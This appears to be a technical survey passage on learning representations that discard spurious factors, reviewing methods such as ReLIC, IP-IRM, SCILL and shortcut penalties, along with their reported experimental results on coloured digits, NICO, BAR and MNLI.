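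### What happens when the augmentation changes the wrong factors

If an augmentation changes part of Zc, that part is style under the theorem, and the representation discards it. Training with half-turn rotations, for example, removes the difference between 6 and 9. Any part of Zs that the augmentation leaves unchanged is content, so the representation keeps it, as happens to saturation when the augmentation shifts only hue. Von Kügelgen and colleagues therefore urge caution in medical imaging, where an augmentation may change factors that matter for a diagnosis.

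A representation with too few dimensions retains only a mixture of the content factors, while one with too many also encodes style in the extra dimensions, because this increases the entropy.

They tested common augmentations on rendered images of seven kinds of object, with known positions, hues and rotations. The table shows how well a simple model could predict some of these factors from the representation, with 1 being a perfect score. For the last row, they changed the hue factors directly and re-rendered the image instead of editing its pixels.

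| Change between views | Object class | Object position | Object hue | Background hue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Small crops | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Rotation | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Changed hue factors | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.00 |

None of these augmentations turns one kind of object into another, so in theory every representation should contain the class. But with small crops alone, the score for the class was 0.14, which is chance level for seven classes. The representation had kept the hue of the background, which was enough to tell most images apart. Adding colour distortion removed this shortcut, and the network learned the class.

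von Kügelgen and colleagues give several reasons for the gap between theory and practice. Editing pixels can produce images that no combination of the factors would produce, and it can change several factors in a correlated way. The theorem also assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation. Their results suggest that it is not enough for an augmentation to leave the relevant factors alone. It should also change every irrelevant factor that is easier to learn.

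### Invariant causal mechanisms

Mitrovic and colleagues, in *Representation Learning via Invariant Causal Mechanisms* (2020), also divide images into content and style, but they require predictions to be invariant. The eventual task is unknown, so they use a substitute task for training. As *Pushing the limits of self-supervised ResNets* (2022) explains, the substitute is to recognise which image a transformed view came from. Their method, ReLIC, adds a second term to the contrastive loss:

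contrastive loss + β · KL(p, p′).

The probabilities p and p′ over the possible source images are computed from two differently transformed views, KL measures the difference between them, and β sets the penalty's strength. With this penalty, a red view and a green view of the same seven must be equally similar to each of the other images. The contrastive term alone mainly requires each view to be closer to its partner than to the other images.

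According to von Kügelgen and colleagues, ReLIC assumes that content and style are independent and does not address whether the learned representation recovers the content. The independence assumption rules out the correlations between Zc and Zs that make shortcuts useful for prediction. ReLIC may still work when the two are correlated, but its causal justification doesn't cover that case.

### Counterfactual examples made by editing

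When no formula can change Zs, such as the sentiment of a review, people or language models can edit the text. Counterfactual data augmentation adds the edited text to the training data with its original label. Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro note in *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2022) that annotators' edits may be too uniform to make a classifier robust.

Their own analysis concerns a different problem. Whoever edits a text first has to decide what its current Zs is, and may consider only the most likely answer. Suppose 90% of reviewers are straightforward and 10% sarcastic, and equal numbers like and dislike the product. The tone of a review then depends on both:

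| Reviewer | Likes the product | Dislikes the product |
|---|---|---|
| Straightforward | positive | negative |
| Sarcastic | neutral | positive |

A positive review comes from a satisfied, straightforward reviewer with probability 0.9 and from a dissatisfied, sarcastic one with probability 0.1. An editor who considers only the first possibility will rewrite the review as a negative one. The network then learns to treat positive and negative reviews alike. But if the reviewer was sarcastic, the counterfactual review would be neutral, and the network doesn't learn from this edit to treat neutral reviews the same way.

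The example works only if the training data contain no neutral reviews. A neutral review must come from a satisfied sarcastic reviewer, so the editor would correctly rewrite it as positive, which would supply the missing connection.

A numerical example in the proof does not depend on missing data. Let X := Z + 2U, where Z is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and U is −1, 0 or 1 with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The value X = 1 can arise from Z = −1 and U = 1, or from Z = 1 and U = 0. The first case is twice as likely, so an editor who guesses the likelier case will change Z to 1 and get X = 3. In the second case, changing Z would give X = −1. Across all values of X, these guesses connect 1 with 3 and −1 with −3, but never connect the two pairs. A representation can therefore distinguish positive from negative values of X and still have the same value before and after every edit, although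 a counterfactually invariant representation must be constant.

Mouli and colleagues recommend sampling the current value of Zs according to its probability given the text, or considering all its likely values. For instance, an annotator could receive the same review several times, with different instructions about whether the author was being sarcastic. Mouli and colleagues did not test this remedy, and it requires someone to know which values are likely for a given text.

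## When the irrelevant change cannot be written down as a transformation

We can swap red and green in any image by applying one rule to every pixel, but no such rule replaces the grass behind a dog with snow. We would have to find the dog's outline, invent whatever the dog was hiding and adjust the light on its fur, and every photograph would need different changes. Changing the style of a drawing or the look of a particular hospital's X-rays raises the same problem.

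One response is to let the group act on the hidden factors instead of the pixels. Suppose a photograph depends only on its animal and its background, and we number the backgrounds from 1 to N. Moving to the next background, and from the last back to the first, is a reversible transformation of the pair (animal, background), and its repetitions form a group. This defines the group precisely, but it doesn't tell us how to change the background in an actual photograph, so we can't average a network's output over the orbit or train on transformed copies. We need another way to get the representation.

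### Disentangled representations

Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, describe what a representation should look like if the world has such a group of symmetries. Let u be the hidden state and x(u) the image it produces. The group G must be a direct product G₁ × … × Gₙ, so that each member combines one member from every subgroup, and members of different subgroups give the same result in either order. A representation φ is disentangled with respect to this decomposition if:

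1. the group also acts on the representation vectors;
2. φ is equivariant, so φ(x(g·u)) = g·φ(x(u));
3. the vector divides into n parts, and each subgroup Gᵢ changes only the i-th part.

For images of the digits 0 and 1 in red or green, one subgroup changes the digit and the other changes the colour. A disentangled representation could have one coordinate for the digit (−1 for zero, 1 for one) and another for the colour (−1 for green, 1 for red). Changing the colour then reverses only the sign of the second coordinate. If we know that colour is irrelevant, we can delete that coordinate, and the remaining representation is invariant to colour.

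The definition itself doesn't require deleting any information. Higgins and colleagues argue that when a representation has to serve many tasks, nobody knows in advance which transformations are nuisances, so it is better to keep all the information and organise it.

The definition depends on how the group is decomposed, and a group can have more than one decomposition. In the example, the group has four members: change nothing, change the digit, change the colour, and change both. We could choose "change both" and "change the colour" as the building blocks instead of "change the digit" and "change the colour". The representation that fits this choice records the digit and whether the colour matches it (say, red with 1 and green with 0). Changing both doesn't affect the match, and changing the colour doesn't affect the digit, so all three conditions hold. But deleting the second coordinate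 works only because the first is the digit. If the blocks are "change both" and "change the digit", the coordinates are colour and match, neither of which is the digit.

Higgins and colleagues call such decompositions possible but not natural. They assume that someone supplies a useful decomposition and leave finding one to later work, suggesting that an agent could discover it by acting in the world. Some groups also cannot be decomposed as we might expect. Rotations of an object in three dimensions do not split into rotations about three axes, because the result of turning it about two different axes depends on the order. All of these rotations must therefore share one part of the vector.

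Caselles-Dupré, Garcia-Ortiz and Filliat (2019), in *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments*, proved that still images alone are not enough to learn how the symmetries act. Suppose an object can be red, green or blue. In one world, the basic colour change runs from red to green to blue, and in another from red to blue to green. Both worlds can produce the same set of images. To distinguish them, a learner needs transitions, each consisting of an image, the action taken and the next image.

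They demonstrated this with a disc that moves on a plane and reappears on the opposite side when it crosses an edge. A standard method recovered the disc's two coordinates from still images, but a second network needed transitions to learn how each movement changes those coordinates, including the jump at the edge.

### Partitions in place of transformations

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning Disentangled Group Representation as Feature*, nevertheless try to learn a disentangled representation from still images. They begin by arguing that contrastive self-supervised methods such as SimCLR, which learn without labels, separate only the factors that the augmentations change, such as colour and rotation, and leave the rest mixed together.

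Their evidence comes partly from STL10, a collection of photographs in ten classes. They divided SimCLR's features into those that respond to the augmentations and those that do not, and a classifier using only the first kind was nearly as accurate as one using them all. This suggests that even the augmented factors were not cleanly separate from the class, unless colour and similar properties alone are enough to recognise the ten classes. They also found that single filters in a contrastively trained network responded to a motorcycle's tyre, engine and background together, which supports the criticism.

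IP-IRM replaces transformations with partitions of the data. For example, the group that changes everything about a digit except its colour divides the images into two orbits, the red images and the green ones. We can describe this partition by listing the images in each subset, even without a formula for turning a red image into a green one. Similarly, a partition into photographs of dogs on grass and photographs of dogs on snow could stand in for a change of background.

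IP-IRM begins with ordinary contrastive learning on all the images, then alternates between two steps. For a subset k, the contrastive loss is

Lₖ(φ, θ) = Σᵢ −log [ exp(θ·zᵢᵀzᵢ′) / Σⱼ exp(θ·zᵢᵀzⱼ) ],

where zᵢ and zᵢ′ are the representations of an image and of its transformed view. The sum over j covers only images and views from the same subset. The number θ stays fixed at 1 and serves only to define a penalty.

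1. Find a partition. Keep φ fixed and look for the division into two subsets that maximises Σₖ [Lₖ + λ₂·(dLₖ/dθ)²].
2. Train for invariance. Add this partition to those found earlier and minimise Σₖ [Lₖ + λ₁·(dLₖ/dθ)²] over φ, summed over all the partitions.

The penalty has the same form as in IRMv1, with the two subsets as environments. A large data set has too many partitions to try them all, so the search uses continuous membership values and rounds them to 0 or 1 at the end.

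A small calculation shows which partition the search prefers. Take one image of each kind (red and green, zero and one), and suppose the representation encodes the digit as ±1 and the colour as ±2. Suppose also that an image and its transformed view have the same representation. There are three ways to divide the four images into equal halves:

| Division | What differs within each half | Loss per image |
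|---|---|---|
| By colour | digit | 0.24 |
| By digit | colour | 0.0007 |
| By whether colour and digit match | both | 0.0001 |

Dividing by colour gives the highest loss, because the images in each half differ only in the digit, which the representation encodes weakly. The penalty ranks the three divisions in the same order. In this example, the search finds the factor that currently dominates the representation.

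Training on this partition forces the network to tell red images apart from other red images, and green from other green, so it must encode the digit more clearly. The network can also keep the colour, because the undivided data set remains among the partitions and colour helps to distinguish images there. According to the proof, the colour moves into its own coordinates. A linear layer between φ and the loss can then set those coordinates to zero, and the same layer is best for both halves.

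### The convergence claim

Wang and colleagues' main theorem is that a representation is fully disentangled, apart from the factors within the augmentations, if and only if the contrastive loss is invariant across each remaining factor's partition. If the search finds a partition where the loss is not invariant, some factor is still mixed with others, and the training step separates it. There are finitely many factors, so the procedure eventually stops with all of them separate.

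This conclusion assumes that the group can turn any image into any other, that each step reaches its optimum, and that the layer between φ and the loss is linear. The proof for the search step also assumes that each factor has only two values and that the data set is large enough to contain the necessary combinations of factors.

The argument for equivariance also has a gap. The proof shows that minimising the loss gives different images different representations. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this is not the same as equivariance, but use it as an approximation.

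The coordinates (digit, match) also give each of the four digit images a different representation. If we repeat the calculation with ±1 for the digit and ±2 for the match, the search divides the images by match instead of by colour. The loss depends only on how similar the representations are, so it doesn't favour natural factors over unnatural ones. When IP-IRM does find colour, this must be partly because of what the network learns easily. The theorem of Caselles-Dupré and colleagues supports this, since it implies that still images don't determine how the symmetries act unless something else restricts the action.

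### Experiments with IP-IRM

In practice, the method found recognisable factors. On coloured images of the digits 0 and 1, the first partition separated red from green. The third separated the digits by slant, which the data set does not label.

On the full set of coloured digits, logistic regression on IP-IRM's features predicted digit and colour with an average accuracy of 92.1%, compared with 86.3% for SimCLR's. IP-IRM also averaged 0.906 over five measures of disentanglement and prediction, compared with 0.873 for SimCLR. One of the five, modularity, measures whether each coordinate carries information about only one factor, which is close to the third condition of the definition. On modularity, IP-IRM scored 0.785, little better than SimCLR's 0.767 and well below the 0.893 of Factor-VAE, a generative model designed to make its coordinates independent. IP-IRM's higher average therefore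 comes mainly from features that are easier to predict from, not from a cleaner division into parts.

IP-IRM also improved classification of photographs. After 400 passes through the data, adding it to SimCLR raised the accuracy of a linear classifier from 78.89% to 84.44% on STL10, and from 66.63% to 69.55% on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Adding it to HCL, a stronger starting method, gave smaller gains of 0.21 and 0.73 points, respectively. In tests with five training images for each of five classes, average accuracy over ten data sets rose from 67.22% to 69.44%.

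The experiment closest to the shortcut problem used NICO, a data set of 25,000 photographs. Class and background are strongly correlated in its training images. For example, most dogs are on grass. Wang and colleagues learned the representations from ImageNet without labels, kept them fixed and trained only a classifier on NICO. MoCo-v2 and SimSiam are two other self-supervised methods.

| Starting method | ImageNet | ImageNet with IP-IRM | NICO | NICO with IP-IRM |
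|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 63.1% | 64.8% | 64.5% | 66.7% |
| MoCo-v2 | 67.3% | 67.6% | 78.0% | 79.5% |
| SimSiam | 68.8% | 69.1% | 66.7% | 70.9% |

The gains on NICO are larger than those on ImageNet in every row, as we would expect if IP-IRM separated some of the background from the animal. The NICO gains are still modest, and some of the improvement may come from features that are better in general.

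### Colour and digit look alike to the search

The search for partitions does not determine whether the factor it finds is irrelevant. In the calculation above, it split the images by colour because the representation encoded colour more strongly than the digit. If we swap the two strengths, with ±2 for the digit and ±1 for the colour, it splits them by digit. Treating every discovered factor as Zs and deleting it would then delete the class.

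Wang and colleagues avoid this with IP-IRM, which separates the factors without deleting any. Which factors to use depends on the later task. They expect a classifier to learn that the background varies within a class and to rely mainly on the factors that better distinguish the classes.

We can test this answer on the coloured digits of Arjovsky and colleagues by assuming that IP-IRM has worked perfectly. Each image then has one coordinate for its shape (low or high digit) and one for its colour. A linear classifier on these coordinates can express the rule that is most accurate in training. That rule follows the colour, so accuracy still falls from 85% in training to 10% after the reversal.

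Separation works better when no labels are flipped. Shape then predicts the label perfectly, while colour is wrong for some of the training images. If logistic regression on the two coordinates runs long enough, it ends up relying on shape alone, however large the colour coordinate is. Separation therefore helps when a model uses a shortcut because the relevant factor is harder to extract, but not when it uses one because Zs adds information about the label.

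Separation also makes outside knowledge easier to use. Someone who knows that colour is irrelevant could repaint a few digits, see which coordinate changes and remove that coordinate. If the representation mixed colour with shape, removing colour would also damage the information about shape. IP-IRM needs only a set of augmentations, not labels or a list of factors, but it doesn't determine which factors are relevant. The decision to remove colour has to come from that person or from later data in which colour and label are no longer correlated.

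### Classes as environments

If the training data have class labels, we know at least one factor that is not context. *Class Is Invariant to Context and Vice Versa* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2022) builds a method on this. The usual principle is that a cat remains a cat whatever the background, so varying contexts can reveal the class. The paper adds the converse, that grass remains grass whatever stands on it, so varying classes, which the data already record, can reveal the context.

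Their method has three stages:

1. Train a context representation with a contrastive loss that compares each image only with others of the same class, plus a penalty like that of IRMv1 with the classes as environments. Within a class, the class itself cannot help to tell images apart, so the representation has to use other properties.
2. Train a classifier to predict the label from the context representation alone, using a loss that exaggerates its reliance on common associations.
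3. Train the final classifier on the original images, giving each a weight proportional to ℓ_context / (ℓ_context + ℓ_main), where the two terms are the losses of the context classifier and the final one on that image.

Suppose most pictures of people throwing something show a grass field. For a typical picture, the context classifier might have a loss of 0.1 and the final classifier a loss of 0.3, which gives a weight of 0.25. For a picture of someone throwing a ball on a beach, the context classifier might have a loss of 2. If the final classifier's loss is still 0.3, the weight rises to 0.87. The rare combination counts more, so the context becomes less useful for predicting the label.

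LfF also weights examples by a biased classifier's errors, but its classifier sees the whole image. Qi and colleagues point out that its errors may therefore reflect a difficult object instead of an unusual context. They compared the methods on digits in ten colours, with each digit tied to one colour in most training images and all colours equally common at test. They also used photographs with artificial corruptions (Corrupted CIFAR-10) and pictures of human actions in typical places (BAR).

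| Data | Share with the typical context | Empirical risk minimisation | LfF | Qi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 99.9% | 20.4% | 56.8% | 66.7% |
| Coloured digits | 99% | 59.2% | 82.5% | 85.3% |
| Coloured digits | 95% | 85.7% | 86.8% | 92.2% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 99% | 25.8% | 31.8% | 37.1% |
| BAR | 99% | 52.9% | 48.1% | 55.3% |
| BAR | 95% | 65.2% | 60.6% | 67.9% |

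The method did best in every row, though by only a few points on the real photographs of BAR. When the training colours were balanced, it did about as well as empirical risk minimisation, while LfF did significantly worse. On PACS, with all networks trained from scratch, the method averaged 55.7%, against 54.3% for empirical risk minimisation.

These results depend on outside information beyond the class labels. At a bias of 99.9%, a batch would need about 1,000 images of a class to include one with an unusual colour, so Qi and colleagues first used LfF's biased model to choose more balanced batches. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, they had to add a classification loss when training the context representation, because contrastive learning discards whatever the augmentations change, and the relevant context there included that kind of noise. They also selected the final models on a fifth of the original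 test set, in which the contexts are balanced, and a practitioner who has such a sample already knows something about which correlation to break.

The method fails when a context occurs with only one class. Qi and colleagues give the example of swimming pools, which in BAR are nearly unique to diving, so the dataset has almost no images of pools without divers. They conjecture that only external knowledge can resolve such cases.

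Flipped labels cause a further difficulty. In the coloured digits of Arjovsky and colleagues, images with the same label vary in both shape and colour, so comparing them gives no reason to treat colour as the context and shape as the class. This method uses only pooled images and labels, and any such method must fail on at least one of Lin and colleagues' two processes.

### Learning the action and the varying part together

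A network can learn how a transformation acts on its representation from the kind of transitions that Caselles-Dupré and colleagues call for. In their version, each movement of the disc multiplies the representation vector by a matrix whose entries are learned in training. The vector needs four coordinates instead of two because a position that wraps around is equivalent to an angle, and a linear map can only rotate an angle if the vector stores it as a point on a circle, which takes two coordinates. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues specified in advance which two coordinates each movement could change.

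Swarnali, Zhang and Hossain (2025), in *Learning Group Actions In Disentangled Latent Image Representations*, let the network learn that division as well. An encoder turns an image x into a vector z, and a learned mask of zeros and ones assigns each coordinate to a varying part z_v or an invariant part z_i. The transformation g acts only on z_v, and a decoder turns the result back into an image. Training minimises the sum of three errors:

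- the difference between the decoded image and the truly transformed image g·x;
- the difference between z_i for x and z_i for g·x;
- the difference between the transformed z_v of x and the z_v of g·x.

Each training example consists of an image, a transformed version of it and the transformation that connects them. All the experiments used rotations. On rotated digits, the decoded images had a signal-to-noise ratio of 30.6 decibels, compared with 18.6 for an earlier method in which people divided the vector by hand.

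To find out what each part contained, Swarnali and colleagues trained classifiers on them separately:

| Data | Complete vector | Varying part | Invariant part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated digits | 92.68% | 93.26% | 19.75% |
| Rotated digits with a white block | 93.27% | 94.18% | 44.18% |
| Adrenal glands | 72.15% | 73.15% | 33.22% |

They count this as a success because the varying part holds nearly all the information needed for classification. But it is the opposite of what we want when removing an irrelevant factor. If we discard the part that varies with rotation because rotation is irrelevant, we lose nearly all the information needed to identify the digit, along with its angle.

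The training objective helps explain this. Rotating a digit moves all its strokes, so a network can meet the objective by storing the strokes in the varying part. No term rewards the network for extracting a description of the digit that stays the same. If the mask assigned every coordinate to the varying part, the second error would be zero because there would be no coordinates left to compare.

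Another experiment combined the varying part of one aeroplane picture with the invariant part of another. The result showed the first aeroplane's orientation against the second picture's sky, so a classifier of orientation should keep the varying part and drop the invariant one. Applying the method to backgrounds instead would require pairs of photographs with the same foreground and a known change of background.

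## Testing whether a representation has dropped the spurious part

Swarnali and colleagues trained classifiers on the parts of their representation to find out what each part contained. Researchers call such a classifier a probe. To test for a shortcut, we would train the probe to predict Zs from φ(X). Three other tests use the predictions instead:

- Worst-subgroup accuracy is the lowest accuracy on any data subgroup.
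- The flip rate is the share of images whose predicted label changes when a transformation replaces them with another image from their orbit.
- Reversed accuracy is the accuracy on test images in which Zs goes with the opposite label from the one it went with in training.

### Four rules for the coloured digits

We can apply these three tests to four simple rules for the coloured digits. The first rule follows the colour, the second predicts the opposite of the first, and the third follows the shape. Suppose also that half of the digits have thick strokes and half lean to the right, whatever their shape, colour or label. The fourth, "mixed" rule follows the shape for thick red and thin green digits. For all others, it predicts "high" if the digit leans to the right.

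| Rule | Training accuracy | Worst subgroup | Flip rate under the colour swap | Reversed accuracy | Accuracy with random colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 85% | 0% | 100% | 10% | 50% |
| Opposite of colour | 15% | 0% | 100% | 90% | 50% |
| Shape | 75% | 75% | 0% | 75% | 75% |
| Mixed | 62.5% | 62.5% | 50% | 62.5% | 62.5% |

The colour rule has the highest average accuracy in training, but it is wrong on every green high image and every red low one. The shape rule is right 75% of the time in all four subgroups.

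If only the mix of data subgroups changes, overall accuracy can't fall below the worst subgroup's accuracy, because it is a weighted average of the subgroup accuracies. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) also measures the gap between average and worst-subgroup accuracy, and takes a high worst-subgroup accuracy with a small gap as a sign of robustness. The gap is 85 points for the colour rule and zero for the shape rule, but it is also zero for the mixed rule, which changes half its predictions when the colours swap. A predictor can also have a gap without using colour, as in the earlier example that was right on 90% of high images and 60% of low ones, where the gap is 15 points.

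This test requires a label for Zs on every test image, and the label has to describe the right factor. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that such labels are costly and often miss the real source of the correlation. Some subgroups may also be missing from the training data. In the paper's thought experiment, all waterbirds appear on water and all landbirds on land. If we redefine the task as classifying the background, every label and subgroup stays the same, but the background is now relevant. The paper proposes telling the network what kind of thing to classify, such as "bird".

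### Changing Zs in a single input

The flip rate compares the predictor's labels for the same image before and after a change, so other differences between images cannot affect the result. But it misses effects that don't alter the predicted label. For example, if colour agreed with the label only 60% of the time in training, it would affect the best predictor's confidence but not its choices, so the flip rate would be zero. Comparing the probabilities, or φ itself, would reveal this. The test also covers only the changes we make, so a colour swap doesn't test whether the predictor relies on saturation.

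Grunenwald and colleagues came close to an orbit test for text by inserting actors' names into film reviews. Pooled over unmodified reviews, reviews with helpful names and reviews with misleading names, accuracy was 73.9% for empirical risk minimisation and 70.4% for invariant risk minimisation with a strong penalty. But a misleading name lowered the first model's accuracy by 18.6 points, compared with 4.9 for the second.

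These drops are averages over positive and negative reviews, so opposite changes in accuracy can partly cancel. If misleading names lowered accuracy by 10 points on positive reviews and raised it by 10 on negative ones, the average drop would be zero. Grunenwald and colleagues warn that some cancellation occurred with the strong penalty. A flip rate avoids this problem because it counts every changed prediction.

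### Reversing the correlation

Reversed accuracy needs no paired images, but a predictor that uses the shortcut backwards scores well on it. The rule that predicts the opposite of the colour scores 90%, better than the shape rule. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026), a paper on training models from pairwise preferences, notes that a method meant to remove a shortcut may overcorrect and make the model rely on it in the opposite direction.

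The paper therefore adds test data in which the spurious attributes keep their usual distribution but carry no information about which option is better. For coloured digits, this means assigning colours at random, so both colour rules score 50%. The paper also measures reliance directly by squaring the part of the model's score that comes from the spurious attributes, so reliance in either direction increases the measure.

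The mixed rule passes both accuracy tests, in that its score is the same in every column, and only the swap shows that it uses colour.

### What a probe can and cannot show

Suppose a representation has one coordinate for shape and one for colour, and the final layer gives colour a weight of zero. A probe can read the colour perfectly, but the predictor doesn't use it. The probe's result still matters if someone later retrains the final layer, because the new layer could give colour a nonzero weight.

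A probe can also predict colour from a representation that contains no colour, since shape alone predicts the colour of 67.5% of the pooled training images.

One solution is to train a separate probe for each label. *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) uses a corresponding condition, that the prediction should be independent of Zs given the label. Among the training images labelled "high", 85% are red, and shape gives no further information about colour. A probe on shape therefore can't beat the 85% accuracy it would get by always answering "red".

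This works only if Zc and Zs are independent given the label. In the example of the two clerks, the handwriting could reveal who wrote a digit, and so which pen they probably used, even among digits with the same label. Repainting the images at random before training and testing the probe is safer. A probe that uses only shape or handwriting then scores about 50%, so a reliably higher score means the representation responds to colour.

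A probe's failure to predict colour is weak evidence that the representation has dropped it. Suppose the representation records whether the stroke is thick and whether the colour matches the thickness. Together these determine the colour, but a linear probe can get at most 75% of randomly coloured images right, because no straight line through the four combinations separates the two colours. If the representation records only the match, no probe can do better than 50%, even though swapping the colour always changes the representation.

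### Do penalties against shortcuts work?

Hong and colleagues tested whether several penalties remove a shortcut without removing useful features. Their model has three kinds of input variable: known concepts C, which experts consider causes of the outcome; unknown concepts U, which are causes nobody has identified; and shortcuts S. The model cannot distinguish U from S in advance.

The comparison covers four penalties. L1 and L2 apply only to the weights on U and S. EYE combines elements of both and favours the known concepts. The fourth, AutoACER's causal effect penalty, is larger for variables with small estimated effects.

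In their artificial data, the outcome is

Y = 4C₁ − ½C₂ + U₁ + 2U₂,

where the four causes are independent and have variance 1. S depends on other variables in training but is independent noise at test. To measure reliance, they fed 100 random values of S to the trained model and calculated the standard deviation of its outputs, which is zero if the model ignores S.

When S was a combination of the known concepts alone, all four penalties worked in a linear model. The L1 and L2 penalties don't apply to weights on known concepts, so there is no reason to use S.

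In the second case,

S = −½C₂ + U₁ + 2U₂, so Y = 4C₁ + S.

The shortcut can now replace both unknown concepts exactly. After S is scaled to variance 1, as in the experiment, its weight would be about 2.3, while the weights on U₁ and U₂ add up to 3. L1 therefore keeps the shortcut and sets the other two weights to zero. The L2 penalty is lowest when S takes over about half of the unknown concepts' contribution to the prediction. The measured results follow this pattern, and only the causal effect penalty removed the shortcut. The outcome was the same in a third case, where S was Y plus noise.

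They also varied the correlation between S and U. All models fitted the training data almost perfectly, but their mean squared errors at test differed greatly:

| Penalty | Correlation −0.04 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.41 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| L1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| L2 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 1.02 | 1.48 |
| EYE | 0.20 | 0.71 | 2.80 | 5.89 |
| Causal effect | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

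L2 and EYE became worse than using no penalty as the correlation grew. L1 had no measurable error in five of the six settings tested, which is better than the paper's general conclusion suggests.

The L2 results also cast doubt on the paper's proposition that L2 never increases a shortcut's weight. The proof shows that L2 shrinks the weights along certain combinations of the variables, which does not guarantee that each individual weight shrinks. In the second case, the true solution gives S no weight, but L2 gives it some.

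The causal effect penalty had a large advantage because Hong and colleagues set its estimates by hand, to 0.001 for the shortcut and 1 for everything else. The experiment shows that the penalty works when the shortcut is already known, but it doesn't test whether the shortcut can be identified from the data.

When a small neural network replaced the linear model, the penalties no longer worked, even when S depended only on known concepts. Hong and colleagues suggest that the later layers may weaken a penalty on the first layer.

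They also tested linear models on features from three real data sets:

- For coloured digits, a suitable penalty removed most of the harm. The known concepts came from a network trained on randomly coloured digits, so they already contained a good description of shape.
- For MNLI, where negation words were the shortcut, penalties stronger than 0.01 reduced reliance on them but also worsened the predictions.
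- For hospital records, the task was to predict the length of stay in intensive care. The experimenters made ten artificial shortcuts from the answer itself, and these proved hard to remove. They counted a variable as a known concept if its correlation with the length of stay exceeded 0.1, which does not establish that it is a cause.

On the digits and MNLI, every penalty except the causal effect penalty pushed the weights of the unknown concepts towards zero but left some weight on the shortcuts. A fall in a shortcut's weight is therefore not enough to judge a penalty, because the useful features may have lost more weight.

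### When inferred subgroups hide a shortcut

EIIL uses a biased model to split the training data into two inferred environments, a majority where the shortcut usually works and a minority where it usually fails. Chen and colleagues give two criteria that the inferred subgroups must meet.

The first condition is falsity exposure. If a function of Zs has the same relation to the label in every inferred subgroup, it must carry no information about the label. Otherwise, the representation could keep that function without increasing the invariance penalty.

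They built a data set, PC-MNIST, that violates this criterion. Each digit's colour agrees with the label 90% of the time, its shape 75% of the time, and the position of a small black patch, placed in one of two corners, 70% of the time. EIIL's ideal split separates images whose colour agrees with the label from those whose colour does not. Since patch position and colour are independent given the label, patch position agrees with the label 70% of the time in both subgroups, so it looks like an invariant feature.

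The second criterion is label balance, which requires the labels to occur in the same proportions in every inferred subgroup. On MNLI, the ratio of the first label to the second was 2.87 in one of EIIL's subgroups and 0.17 in the other. With such different ratios, even a relevant phrase would have a different relation to the label in each subgroup, as the damaged vessel does at clinics with different shares of ill patients. A method that requires this relation to be stable would therefore penalise the phrase.

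Chen and colleagues designed a method, SCILL, to meet both criteria. Like EIIL, it starts from a biased reference model, but it divides the data differently:

1. Split the examples by the reference model's output, and keep splitting until that output no longer helps to predict the label within any subgroup, according to a statistical test.
2. Weight the examples so that each subgroup has the same proportions of labels.
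3. Train with an invariance penalty across the subgroups.

If the reference model uses all the information Zs carries about the label and nothing else, the first step makes Zs uninformative within each subgroup. Chen and colleagues prove that the best predictor is then independent of Zs given the label. The proof assumes that Zc and Zs are also independent given the label, and a reference model that partly uses Zc would not satisfy its conditions.

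The table shows accuracy on PC-MNIST when colour and patch are random at test time. EIIL and SCILL both use the invariant risk minimisation penalty. The columns differ in the data used to choose settings such as the penalty weight.

| Method | Held-out training images | Held-out images, weighted by inferred subgroup | Images from the test distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical risk minimisation | 50.6% | – | 54.5% |
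| EIIL | 50.6% | 51.0% | 63.6% |
| SCILL | 62.5% | 67.5% | 67.5% |
| SCILL without label weights | 51.0% | 50.9% | 53.5% |

SCILL did best in every column, but only when it used the label weights. When a perfect predictor of the label from Zs replaced the learned reference model, SCILL reached 70.9% in the middle column, still below the 75% achievable from shape.

The patch alone can't explain EIIL's low accuracy. A predictor that made the best possible use of shape and patch would still choose the label indicated by the shape, with 87.5% confidence when the patch agreed and 56% when it did not, so it would score 75% at test. EIIL's network must also have learned the shape imperfectly or continued to use colour.

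HANS is a test set designed to expose reliance on word overlap between two sentences. With settings chosen using held-out training data, SCILL with the same penalty scored 69.1% on HANS, compared with 65.4% for EIIL. Two other methods that used the same reference model about matched SCILL, scoring 69.2% and 69.1%.

### Choosing settings without the test distribution

EIIL's best result on PC-MNIST depended on access to images from the test distribution. Without them, it did no better than empirical risk minimisation. We can see why in the original coloured digits, where a network that follows colour scores 85% on held-out training images and one that follows shape scores 75%. If we chose the penalty weight by this accuracy, we would choose a penalty too weak to remove the shortcut, even if a stronger one would have worked.

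*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) showed how much this choice affects comparisons. The study tested nine methods on seven image data sets, gave each method 20 random combinations of settings, and repeated the whole process three times, training 45,900 networks in total. For each data set, it held out each environment in turn for testing.

| Data used to choose settings | Coloured digits, empirical risk minimisation | Coloured digits, IRM | All data sets, empirical risk minimisation | All data sets, best method |
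|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training environments | 52.0% | 51.8% | 67.0% | 67.2% |
| Each training environment left out in turn | 34.2% | 36.3% | 63.8% | 64.7% |
| Images from the test environment | 58.5% | 70.2% | 68.9% | 69.4% |

Invariant risk minimisation lost its advantage on the coloured digits when the experimenters did not use the test environment. The 52% average accuracy is about what we would expect if the networks scored 10% in the reversed environment and 73% in each of the other two, so it does not mean that they were near chance everywhere.

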